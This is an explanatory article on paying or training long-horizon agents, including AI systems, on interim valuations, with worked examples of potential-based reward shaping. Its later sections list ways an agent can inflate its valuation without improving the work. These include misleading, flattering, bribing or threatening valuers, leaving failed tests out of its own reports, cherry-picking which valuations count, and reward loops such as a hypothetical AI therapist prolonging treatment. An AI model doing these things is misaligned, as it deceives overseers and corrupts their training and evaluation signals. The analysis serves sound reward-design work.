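# Rewarding long-horizon agents with interim valuations set by other agents

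## What does it mean to reward an agent with interim valuations?

An interim valuation is an estimate of what unfinished work will turn out to be worth. Examples include a share price, a manager's mid-year rating of a project, and a forecaster's probability that a new drug will pass its trial. Companies and investors have long paid people based on such estimates because the real results of their decisions can take years to appear, and AI developers now use them to train and test systems on slow tasks. The obvious weakness of this practice is that an agent that gains from a high valuation has a reason to raise it, even in ways that don't improve the work.

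### The delay problem

Suppose a firm gives a project to an agent and can measure the result only after a year. The firm is the *principal*, the party that wants the result. The agent could be an employee, a contractor or an AI system. It is a *long-horizon agent* because the result, or *outcome*, arrives long after most of the actions that led to it. The firm cannot wait a year to decide what to pay, whether to keep funding the project or, if the agent is an AI system, how to train it further.

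Waiting for results hurts training most. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries something, the training procedure gives the attempt a number called the *reward*, and the procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Discounting* makes rewards that arrive at different times comparable by shrinking the later ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, training aims to make the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … large, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. At γ = 0.9 per quarter, a reward of 100 that is a year away counts for about 66.

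A single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about the individual steps. A run might contain thousands of actions, some useful and some harmful, that all receive the same final reward. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, says this kind of reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens. Luck adds to the problem, because a forecast can be right through a lucky guess or wrong despite good evidence, as *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes.

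Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much luck in the reward harms learning, using school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small language model earned reward for getting close to the right answer. For another copy, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage, tossed a coin with that bias, and rewarded closeness to 0 or 100 depending on the toss. A control copy earned reward only for writing its answer in the correct format. The copy trained on the true answers got about 75% of problems right, the control about 67.5%, and the copy trained on coin tosses about 65%. At this small scale of 512 examples, a correct but noisy signal was no better than no signal about the answer.

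### Marks and valuers

When an outcome is delayed, the usual response is to have someone estimate now what the work is worth. This interim valuation of unfinished work, or of an unsold asset, is a *mark*. The *valuer* who produces it may be a market, a rater, a forecaster or another AI system. *Settlement* is when the measured outcome replaces the mark. The vocabulary comes from accounting, where *mark-to-market* means recording gains and losses from current valuations before anything is sold or finished. A fund that bought shares at 100 and still holds them at 120 records a gain of 20, although it has received no money. If it later sells at 90, settlement turns the recorded gain into a loss of 10.

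Marks come as traded prices, ratings or forecasts. The clearest example of a price comes from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay 100 cents if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Levy used such prices as a training reward. The models trained on the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on the prediction market Polymarket and were rewarded for forecasts close to the current price, so training did not have to wait for any event. On Levy's scale, where higher is better, the trained models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, averaged between −0.42 and −0.31, against −0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores measure how closely the forecasts matched the market, and do not directly measure how well they predicted events.

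Chatbots are often trained with ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this method developed in domains where designing a reward function is hard. More recent systems replace the human rater with an AI judge and a rubric, a written list of criteria. In forecasting, the judge can use a rubric to score the quality of an agent's research before the event's outcome is known.

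A mark can be a forecast of the final result. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads the first part of a coding agent's run and predicts the reward the agent would get at the end. Training on these predictions beat a method that ran every attempt to completion by 1.9 percentage points and used 52.7% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Here the forecast saves computation rather than months of waiting, but it replaces the final result in the same way.

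The categories overlap, since a prediction-market price is also a forecast, but they are worth separating because an agent would need different means to move them. Anyone with money can move a price by trading. To move a rating or a forecast, the agent has to change what the rater or forecaster sees or believes.

Marks also serve two purposes. As a training reward, a mark changes the model. As an evaluation score, it affects whether people promote, fund or deploy the agent. *ForecastBench* (2024) used marks for evaluation. It penalized AI forecasts on open market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, and switched to the true answer once a question resolved. A model that forecasts 70% when the crowd forecasts 60% gets a penalty of 0.01 while the question is open, which then becomes 0.09 if the event happens or 0.49 if it does not. The justification was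 that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. This is reasonable for questions close to resolving, but slow questions are scored against the crowd forecast in place of the true answer for a long time. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm, observed in its commentary *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, and that those leaned toward the shortest horizons.

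Marks can still be a reasonable choice, especially when they are market prices, which are often good estimates. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) tested several models on 120 prediction markets at three points before settlement, and none produced better probabilities than the latest market price. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between outcomes and prices as trading "variance for bias". An outcome is authoritative but arrives once and depends on chance, while prices arrive all the time but can reflect traders' herding and mistakes or the distortions of a thin market.

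Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, discuss when to train a forecaster on market prices and when to train it on outcomes. In their example, a question asked in December is whether a rocket launch will succeed. The developer can train on the market price in December, the price in February after early test results, or the outcome in March. If the training data contain few similar events, the December price is likely to be much closer to the true probability than a yes-or-no outcome. With many similar events, luck averages out and the outcome becomes the better label. The February price falls between the two and can be better than both, because it reflects news that nobody had in December. Where no market exists, Lee and colleagues suggest that a later forecast from an AI model could replace the price, which would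 be a step toward training forecasters on one another's forecasts. They also warn that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to do better than the market.

This analysis assumes that the error in a mark comes from the valuers and doesn't depend on what the agent does. That assumption nearly holds for a small model guessing at election odds, but it holds much less well for an agent that runs the project being valued.

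### The agent's own estimate

Reinforcement learning already has a tool for handling delayed rewards that resembles an interim valuation. A *value function* estimates the total discounted future reward an agent can expect from a given state. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) trains one for AI research agents. Just before each research action, a component called the critic forecasts how much more reward the agent will gain if it continues with its current policy. The forecast can rise after a failed experiment, which brings no reward by itself but may rule out a wrong hypothesis and make later progress possible.

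A value function and a mark both attach a number to a half-finished project, but they differ mainly in how training uses that number. A value function helps the training procedure decide which actions deserve credit for reward, but it is not part of the reward. If it rates a state too highly, the agent gets no extra reward for being there, and the lower-than-predicted rewards that follow give the procedure evidence to correct the estimate, though bad estimates can still mislead training for a while. When the developer rewards the agent based on marks, the mark becomes part of the reward. The agent then receives more reward for reaching an overvalued state, at least until settlement, so ordinary training will steer it toward such states.

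Some methods reward the agent for each change in its predicted success. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), a study of a card game, lists several recent examples. This form of reward, known as potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions.

Valuers also bring their own information and interests. Their information is the reason to consult them. Traders may have read news that the agent has not seen, and a rater may have watched many similar projects fail. But none of these valuers aims purely at an accurate estimate of the outcome. A trader wants a profit, a human rater may want to finish quickly, and an AI judge has whatever tendencies its training left in it.

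An agent may be able to influence its interim valuations, or marks, by trading in the market that prices its project or by writing the report that the rater reads. *Mark manipulation* is an action that an agent takes to move the mark rather than to improve the outcome. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from the problem that standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a secure reward function and can perform poorly when the agent can influence the process that generates its feedback.

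### Training on account values and training on outcomes

A direct example of training on marks comes from finance. Li (2026), in *Towards Smarter Trading*, a University of Washington thesis, trained a small language model to trade five American stocks. The model reads a week of price history along with news and company accounts, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. It also sets two exit prices, one for taking a profit and one for cutting a loss. To score a decision, Li simulates the next five trading days twice, once with the account following the decision and once with it doing nothing. If the stock reaches an exit price, the position counts as sold at that price. Any position still open on the fifth day is valued at that day's closing price, which is mark-to-market.

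The profit reward is tanh(x / 0.02), where x is the difference between the two final account values as a fraction of the account's value on the decision day. The tanh function keeps the reward between −1 and +1, so one lucky week cannot dominate. If the model puts $1,000 of a $10,000 account into a share that rises 10% without reaching an exit price, the gain is 1% of the account and the reward is tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, before an adjustment for the size of the trade. In the second stage of training, this profit term had a weight of 0.60, and the rest went to terms such as correct formatting and following trading rules.

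Training modestly raised the model's average return over a test period of 101 trading days, from 1.22% to 1.96%, while buying and holding the five shares returned 3.14%. Li based the reward on the fifth-day price so that exit prices had time to trigger and unrelated events had little time to interfere. That price is close to the final outcome for a trader who holds shares for a few days, but for an investor with a ten-year horizon it would be a very early interim valuation. The simulation also replays recorded prices, so the model's purchases cannot push up the closing price that determines its reward, whereas in a live market they could.

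At the other extreme, some developers use no interim valuations. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions built from news stories. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability. A separate, fixed model, which had access to later news but not to the forecast, determined what had happened. There were no intermediate rewards. The final reward was log(*p*) if the event occurred and log(1 − *p*) if it did not, where *p* is the forecast probability. Under this rule, a forecaster maximises its expected reward by stating its true belief.

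On 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that. Levy's own attempt to train on resolved questions, by contrast, ended with models that answered 50% to everything. The two projects differed in model size and much else, but one notable difference is that Levy's training recipe divided rewards by their standard deviation, a step that Turtel and colleagues left out. In a note of October 2026, Levy concedes that later work found calibration improves without this step, and that this weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. Noisy outcomes do hinder training, but they don't seem to make it unworkable.

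Turtel and colleagues trained on events that had already resolved, so they did not have to wait for outcomes, even though the time from forecast to answer ran from days to several weeks. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on live events and kept the wait short by picking questions due to resolve the next day. Their system stores each forecast in the evening, looks up the answer a day later, and only then assigns the reward.

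Both methods depend on the fact that a model's forecast doesn't affect the event, so an archive of old news can score any forecast the model might have made. An archive can't show how last year's project would have gone under a different plan, but a simulator can, where one exists. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) trains a judge for Freeciv, a long strategy game in which the current score often doesn't match the eventual result, even when nobody manipulates it. The judge was trained on the results of playing saved positions forward. For a firm with a year-long project and no simulator, a mark may be the only feedback available in time.

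### A running example

Suppose a project lasts four quarters. At the start, outside valuers put its worth at 40. They revise this to 45 after one quarter and to 50 after two, and leave it at 50 after three. At the end of the fourth quarter, the principal measures the outcome at 50.

Now suppose the agent finds some way to make each of the three quarterly marks 20 higher, and does nothing else differently.

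| | Start | After quarter 1 | After quarter 2 | After quarter 3 | Settlement, after quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without manipulation | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| With manipulation | 40 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

The principal ends up with a project worth 50 in both cases, but during the year it sees only one row of the table. A mark of 70 after two quarters could mean that the project is going very well, that the valuers have made an honest mistake, or that the agent has been influencing the valuers. Even the fall to 50 at settlement doesn't show which explanation is right, since good projects sometimes have a bad final quarter. Whether the agent benefits from influencing the valuers depends on how its reward uses the three interim marks.

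## When does paying on interim valuations change what the agent should do?

Paying an agent on interim valuations does not have to change what it should do. If the principal pays for every rise in the valuation, charges for every fall, and keeps doing so until the measured outcome replaces the last valuation, the agent eventually gives back whatever it gained by inflating a valuation. Most practical schemes differ from this one, and many of the differences make inflation profitable. Some schemes can reward an agent for never finishing, even when every valuation is accurate.

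### Why an inflated mark can cancel out

Take the four-quarter project again. Let m₀ be the mark at the start, m₁, m₂ and m₃ the marks after the first three quarters, and m₄ the outcome that the principal measures at settlement. If the principal pays the agent the change in the mark every quarter, the agent receives

(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) + (m₄ − m₃) = m₄ − m₀.

Each interim mark is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out and the sum telescopes to the outcome minus the starting mark.

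The quarterly payments are 5, 5, 0 and 0 without manipulation and 25, 5, 0 and −20 with it, and both add up to 10. The manipulating agent gets its money earlier but ends the year no richer, and it is worse off if influencing the valuers took any effort. Honest mistakes by the valuers cancel in the same way, so the valuations don't have to be accurate for the scheme to be safe.

The starting mark, m₀, does not cancel out of the agent's total pay, so an agent that writes the proposal valuers use to set m₀ gains by making the project look worse than it is. A starting mark of 30 instead of 40 would double its pay from 10 to 20.

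### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has a more general version of this result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what extra reward a designer can add to a task without changing the best *policy*, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Their answer starts by giving every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

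F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the agent applies to its ordinary task reward. Every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse holds too. The potential usually expresses a guess about how promising a state is, but the theorem doesn't need the guess to be good.

The proof uses the same cancellation. The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on the first step and loses Φ(s₁) on the second, which discounting multiplies by γ, so the two cancel. After N steps the discounted total of the extra rewards is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that nearly optimal policies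 also remain nearly optimal. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in operations research in 1975.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any change to the reward that departs from the formula, other than rescaling the original reward, can alter the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. Such a change may still work in a particular case, but it has no general guarantee.

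Unlike the potentials in the original theorem, marks can change even when the project has not, because valuers change their minds. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the proof to potentials that vary with time, provided each payment uses the potentials as they stood when the agent visited the states. Suppose the valuers adopt a new method after the second quarter and decide that the first-quarter mark should have been 55 rather than 45. The principal still has to pay 50 − 45 for the second quarter, because 45 is the mark it used in the first payment. If it pays 50 − 55 instead, the honest agent's total falls from 10 to 0.

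A second difficulty arises in finite tasks, where the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish and depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. The first brings no task reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second brings a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, and prefers the first state whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops.

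The project that pays changes through settlement already follows this rule. Its last payment is the outcome minus the last mark, which equals a task reward of 50 combined with a drop in potential from m₃ to zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states that, for systems that control language-model agents, the shaped objective without discounting equals the task objective minus a constant when the final potential is zero. Its experiments use no interim potentials and reward only the final quality of the work.

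Safe shaping leaves partial progress unrewarded when the agent misses the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that a final potential of zero gives every finite run that misses the goal the same total. If the principal cancels the four-quarter project after the third quarter and follows Grześ's rule, the agent's total is −40 whether it worked hard or did nothing. To pay for the unfinished work without giving up the guarantee, the principal would need to measure what that work is worth, and that measurement would then serve as the outcome.

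### Valuers' beliefs as part of the state

The theorem applies to potentials that depend on the state, and a mark depends on what the valuers believe. In both rows of the running example, the project is in the same condition after two quarters, but its mark is 50 in one row and 70 in the other. If the state included only the project's condition, one state would have two potentials and the formula would make no sense.

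The solution is to count the valuers' beliefs as part of the state. The state then includes the work done, the money spent, and what the valuers have read and concluded. Misleading a valuer can move the agent from a state with potential 50 to one with potential 70, just as a real improvement might. The agent receives a payment for the move and loses it at settlement. The proof holds whether or not the agent reached the high-potential state honestly.

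Several extensions of the theorem support this reading. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classes a fixed potential over beliefs as ordinary shaping on an enlarged set of states. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the guarantee for potentials that depend on the whole history of states the agent has visited, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the approach to potentials that depend on any set of variables. These extensions can cover valuers' beliefs, which come from what has happened, what the agent has shown them and what they hear elsewhere.

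The agent doesn't need to know what the valuers believe. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) points out that the telescoping sum holds for each run, so it also applies to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

### How payment schemes lose the cancellation

The table shows what the agent earns under six schemes, with and without the extra 20 on each interim mark.

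| What the principal pays | Honest | Manipulated | Gain from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes, through settlement | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Changes, stopping after quarter 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Rises only, through settlement | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Levels, with the outcome as the last entry | 195 | 255 | 60 |
| Plain changes, discounted at 0.95 a quarter | 9.75 | 12.60 | 2.85 |
| Shaping formula, discounted at 0.95 a quarter | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |

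If payments stop after the third quarter, the manipulating agent keeps 25 + 5 + 0 = 30 and avoids the charge of 20. Payments can stop early when an employee leaves, a firm sells the project, or a developer cuts off every training run after a fixed number of steps. Principals use holdbacks and clawbacks to prevent agents from avoiding such charges.

Heavy discounting over a long run can also make the gap small. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, runs could last 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so only about 4% of the final potential remained in the total at the time limit. The four-quarter project is too short for discounting to have this effect. With a discount factor of 0.95 a quarter, an agent that stops after the third quarter keeps about 17 of the 20 even under the correct shaping formula.

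A final potential that does not cancel can be easy to miss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains language models with a bonus for well-organised reasoning, which a separate model scores and which the trained model receives only if its answer is correct. The paper presents the bonus as potential-based and offers a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. In the paper's derivation, however, the interim scores cancel but the discounted score of the finished response remains, so the bonus can change which policy is best. For example, if correctness and the bonus each have a weight of 0.5 and there is no discounting, a policy that is right 95% of the time with an average reasoning score of 0.5 earns about 0.71, while one that is right 90% of the time with an average score of 0.9 earns about 0.86. The bonus may still be useful, since its purpose is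 to favour good reasoning among correct answers.

Paying only for rises, as an annual bonus does if it can never fall below zero, also removes the charge at settlement. The manipulating agent again earns 30, and it can earn more by letting the mark fall and pushing it up again. If the mark goes from 40 to 65, falls to 50 and rises to 70 before an outcome of 50, the agent is paid for rises of 25 and 20, a total of 45.

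The best-known case of such a loop is a simulated bicycle experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted by Klassen, which rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point. Khabibullaev and Dandekar reproduced the problem on two small navigation tasks by giving a bonus only for steps that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal. The agent could earn up to about 2 in discounted reward by shuttling between two neighbouring squares, roughly as much as by reaching the goal. No agent learned either task in their 20 training runs with this bonus, although agents with no bonus mastered the easier one.

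Caps on payments cause a related problem, even when they apply equally to gains and losses. If no quarterly payment can exceed 10 in either direction, an agent can raise the marks to 50, then 60, then 70. It collects 10 each time, and the cap limits its loss at settlement to 10, so it ends with 20 while the honest agent ends with 10.

Paying on levels means rewarding the agent with the mark itself each quarter. The honest agent receives 45 + 50 + 50 + 50 = 195 and the manipulating agent 65 + 70 + 70 + 50 = 255. Each point of inflation now adds to the reward in every quarter it lasts, and settlement doesn't reverse any of that gain. Paying on levels also distorts an honest agent's choices, because the agent earns another 50 for each quarter it delays settlement. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns about the same effect in training, where bonuses that repeat at every step can favour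 longer runs and delayed endings.

Discounting also stops the gain and the later loss from cancelling, though less obviously. Suppose the principal pays the unadjusted change in the mark, and the agent values a payment at 0.95 of what the same payment would be worth a quarter earlier. The manipulating agent gains an extra 20 in the first quarter and returns it without interest three quarters later, when the loss counts for only 20 × 0.95³. Its advantage is 20(1 − 0.95³), or about 2.85.

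Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping formula into the plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a second term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). The second term is the interest, and with γ = 0.95 it deducts 5% of the new mark each quarter. An extra 20 on the mark therefore reduces the agent's reward by 1 in each of the first three quarters. Discounted, these deductions total 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025, the same 2.85.

The interest rate has to match the agent's own discount rate. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists a matching discount among the conditions for safe shaping. A developer usually chooses an AI system's discount factor in training, but an employer can only guess how impatient a manager is. If the scheme uses a discount factor of 0.95 and the manager's true factor is 0.90, the manager gains about 2.7 by inflating the marks by 20. If the manager doesn't discount at all, the same inflation loses 3, and understating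 the marks by 20 gains 3.

### Marks that bring resources

So far the marks have affected only the agent's pay, but they can also bring in resources before settlement, as when fund managers use interim valuations to raise new money. The payments still cancel, but the outcome now depends on the mark. In Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem for changing potentials, shaping must leave both the task reward and how actions lead to new states unchanged. Introducing marks that steer money towards a project violates the second condition.

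Suppose the principal gives an extra budget of 12 to any project with a mark above 60 after the first quarter, and the money raises the outcome by 8. The honest agent misses the threshold, settles at 50 and earns 10. The manipulating agent settles at 58 and earns 18. The principal has spent 12 to gain 8, and might have used the money better elsewhere.

In this example the principal could deduct the 12 from the outcome before paying. The manipulating agent would then earn 6, less than if it had been honest. The correction works if the deduction matches what the resources were worth to the principal, which is hard to know for resources such as scarce computing time. If the extra budget had raised the outcome by 20, the principal would have benefited from the inflated mark, and the problem would be a budget rule that underfunded a good project.

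### What an agent learns along the way

The cancellation theorem is about which policy is best, but training may not find that policy. The agent receives the reward for an inflated mark long before the deduction at settlement. If it trains mostly on short stretches of experience, it could learn to inflate marks even under a scheme where inflation never brings a net gain.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured a similar effect in a task where the agent must cross a line of lava through a single gap. Their potentials were negative, rose towards zero at the goal, and were also zero once a run had ended, including in lava. Halfway along the route, a step into lava therefore gave an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. The shaping rewards over a whole run added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, so dying was never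 the better choice. But with a potential based on straight-line distance, 53% of runs in early training ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

The same experiments show that marks can help even though they cancel. With a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal, trained agents reached the goal in 93% of final test runs, compared with 76% for agents without shaping and 61% for those with the straight-line potential. Good marks help because they give the agent early evidence of which actions are promising. Ideally, the potential equals the true value of each state, so the agent can tell from a single step whether an action was a mistake.

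A mark used this way works much like a value function. Bahrpeyma recounts a result by Wiewiora (2003) that, for simple learning methods, adding potential-based rewards is equivalent to using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of value. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the exact equivalence fails when potentials change during training, because an initial estimate can't include revisions that valuers haven't made yet.

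### When accurate marks still mislead

Paying an agent on the level of interim valuations can go badly wrong even if the agent never tampers with them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that mix up how good a state is in itself (*reward*) with how good it is because of what it can lead to (*value*). A principal who pays on the level of the valuation treats value as if it were reward.

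Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Choosing "move" there succeeds with only a small probability ε, and takes the agent to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From the stepping stone, the agent can stay indefinitely or move to the goal, which brings a large reward M, and then return to the common state. The principal wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves, for an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy goes to the stepping stone and stays there, for an average of −1.

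With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, the best policy reaches the goal about once every 102 steps and earns an average reward of about 9.8 per step. A state's value is the total reward above that average that the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. If we set the common state's value to 0, the stepping stone has a value of about 979 and the goal about 990. The stepping stone is worth nearly as much as the goal because it is only one move away.

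Marklund and colleagues say that a substitute reward has a *degree of conflation* β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

The substitute reward equals the true reward at β = 0 and pure value at β = 1. With β = 0.1, it is about 97 at the stepping stone and about 999 at the goal. An agent that stays on the stepping stone receives about 97 at every step, while an agent that always moves averages only about 10.7 because it spends nearly all its time in the common state. The substitute reward therefore favours staying, which is the worst policy under the true reward. With these numbers, the same is true for any β above roughly 0.011.

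By the general theorem, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation β, however small, the best policy under the substitute reward is the worst under the true one once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.1, this means ε below 1/30 and M above 900.

This example involves no manipulation, and the values are exactly right about what the agent *could* achieve from each state if it acted well. A valuer who had watched the agent stay at the stepping stone for a year would presumably lower the valuation. So the result applies to valuers who keep believing that completion is close, or who assess the project without considering who is running it.

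Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the environment. Some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average. Long projects can easily have both properties, because settlement is rare by definition and an agent can often keep a project nearly finished with modest effort.

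One of their illustrations comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Another example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward when a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward, so the therapist might earn the most by repeating the short exercises indefinitely.

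Ratings can unintentionally bring value into a reward function. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure. A person who compares two unfinished attempts will prefer the one that moves towards the treasure, although neither has reached it. The standard method for learning rewards from such choices assumes that people compare only the reward each attempt has already earned. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1), if people also count what each attempt may still lead to and compare single steps from the same starting point.

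The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real settings. How often the problem appears in practice is an open question. But the mechanism requires only a small repeated payment for being close to success and a long wait after each success.

Paying the agent the true reward plus the change in value removes the problem in the three-state example. Staying on the stepping stone then earns −1 per step, because the value there doesn't change. With perfectly accurate values and the shaping formula, the total payment for an action is on average its *advantage*, the difference between taking that action and taking the best one. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who noted that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policies, but found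 that agents performed poorly in several environments when the reward was a learned approximation of it. The shaping theorem holds even when marks are inaccurate, because each error enters the total twice with opposite signs, but errors in a learned advantage need not cancel like that.

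## How can an agent raise its valuation without improving the outcome?

An honest agent raises its mark by improving the project. The valuers see evidence of the improvement, revise their opinion and record a higher mark, and the principal pays accordingly:

action → project → evidence → valuers' opinion → recorded mark → reward.

An agent can get the same reward without improving the outcome if it can act on one of the later links. It can also work on the part of the project the valuers watch and neglect the part the principal cares about.

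### Six ways to move a mark

When the mark is a market price, the agent can raise its reward by trading the asset to move the price. It gains most when a small amount of trading sets the price of a much larger holding. A trader with a large bet tied to a contract's closing price can buy that contract heavily in the last minutes of the day, and funds can do something similar at the end of a reporting period.

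An agent can sometimes raise its valuation just by offering to buy. Over eight months in 2011, the trading firm DRW submitted more than 2,500 bids for an interest-rate contract without completing a purchase, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The exchange valued open contracts every day, and DRW placed many of its bids in the period that determined the valuation, knowing the bids would raise it. A higher valuation brought the firm payments on contracts it already held. Exchanges call this daily valuation a "settlement price", but it is a mark, because the contract is still open.

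The agent can also change the evidence that valuers see (action → evidence → valuers' opinion → mark → reward). For example, an agent that writes its own progress reports can leave out a failed test. Gamblers may have changed the evidence by tampering with a weather sensor. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that Polymarket users twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris in April 2026. The French weather service then filed a complaint about tampering with the system that measures temperatures at Charles de Gaulle airport. Police were investigating, and Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader had made thousands of dollars.

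An agent can threaten or bribe its valuer into giving a higher valuation, and so earn more reward, without changing the evidence. In March 2026, the Times of Israel journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that a missile had hit open ground in Israel. A Polymarket bet depended on whether a missile had struck that day, and an interception would have counted as "no". Gamblers who had bet on "no" threatened him to make him change his report, and at least one offered him a share of the profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CTech reported that someone also sent him a forged email exchange in which he seemed to admit that the missile had been intercepted. Fabian kept his report unchanged and went to the police. An agent that can choose its own valuer can raise its valuation more easily by picking a lenient one.

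Even when valuers are honest and the evidence is accurate, an agent can raise its reward by choosing which valuations count. Suppose it runs two projects, each worth 50, and the valuers independently overstate or understate each one by 10 with equal probability. If the agent sees both draft valuations and submits only the higher one, its recorded valuation is 60 three times out of four and 40 otherwise, for an average of 55. The agent can also gain by requesting a valuation just after a good test result and postponing one after a bad result.

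An agent can also raise its valuation by altering the number the valuers recorded, without changing their opinion. Polymarket settles some bets on the war in Ukraine by consulting a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a false Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad. 404 Media reported that the advance disappeared from the map after the bet paid out. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* reports that traders had put more than $1.3 million through this market, and that the institute said the edit did not affect its official assessments.

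Finally, an agent can bring about the event that the valuers are forecasting (action → forecast event → mark → reward). In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words such as "Bitcoin" and "staking". Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people had bet $84,000 on which words would come up. Armstrong did say the words, so nobody falsified anything. On a long project, valuers may forecast a milestone because it usually signals progress. If they forecast whether a prototype will ship by June, the agent can ship one that doesn't work. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict even when the agent has no such plan.

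The sensor, the missile report, the war map and the earnings call all affected, or could have affected, the final result of a bet and not just an interim price. Paying for changes in the mark through settlement cancels out inflated interim marks, but not an inflated final measurement. If the agent in the four-quarter project gets the principal to measure an outcome of 70 when the true figure is 50, its pay rises from 10 to 30, and no later payment reverses the increase.

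### Acts that look like honest work

Of these six channels, only trading requires a market. An agent can mislead, flatter or threaten valuers just by communicating with them, so any language model that writes to its valuers could try this.

Honest agents also communicate with valuers. A principal wants the agent to disclose good results, explain why a setback matters less than it seems, and tell the valuers when they have made a mistake. Each of these acts can raise the valuation and can be either sincere or manipulative.

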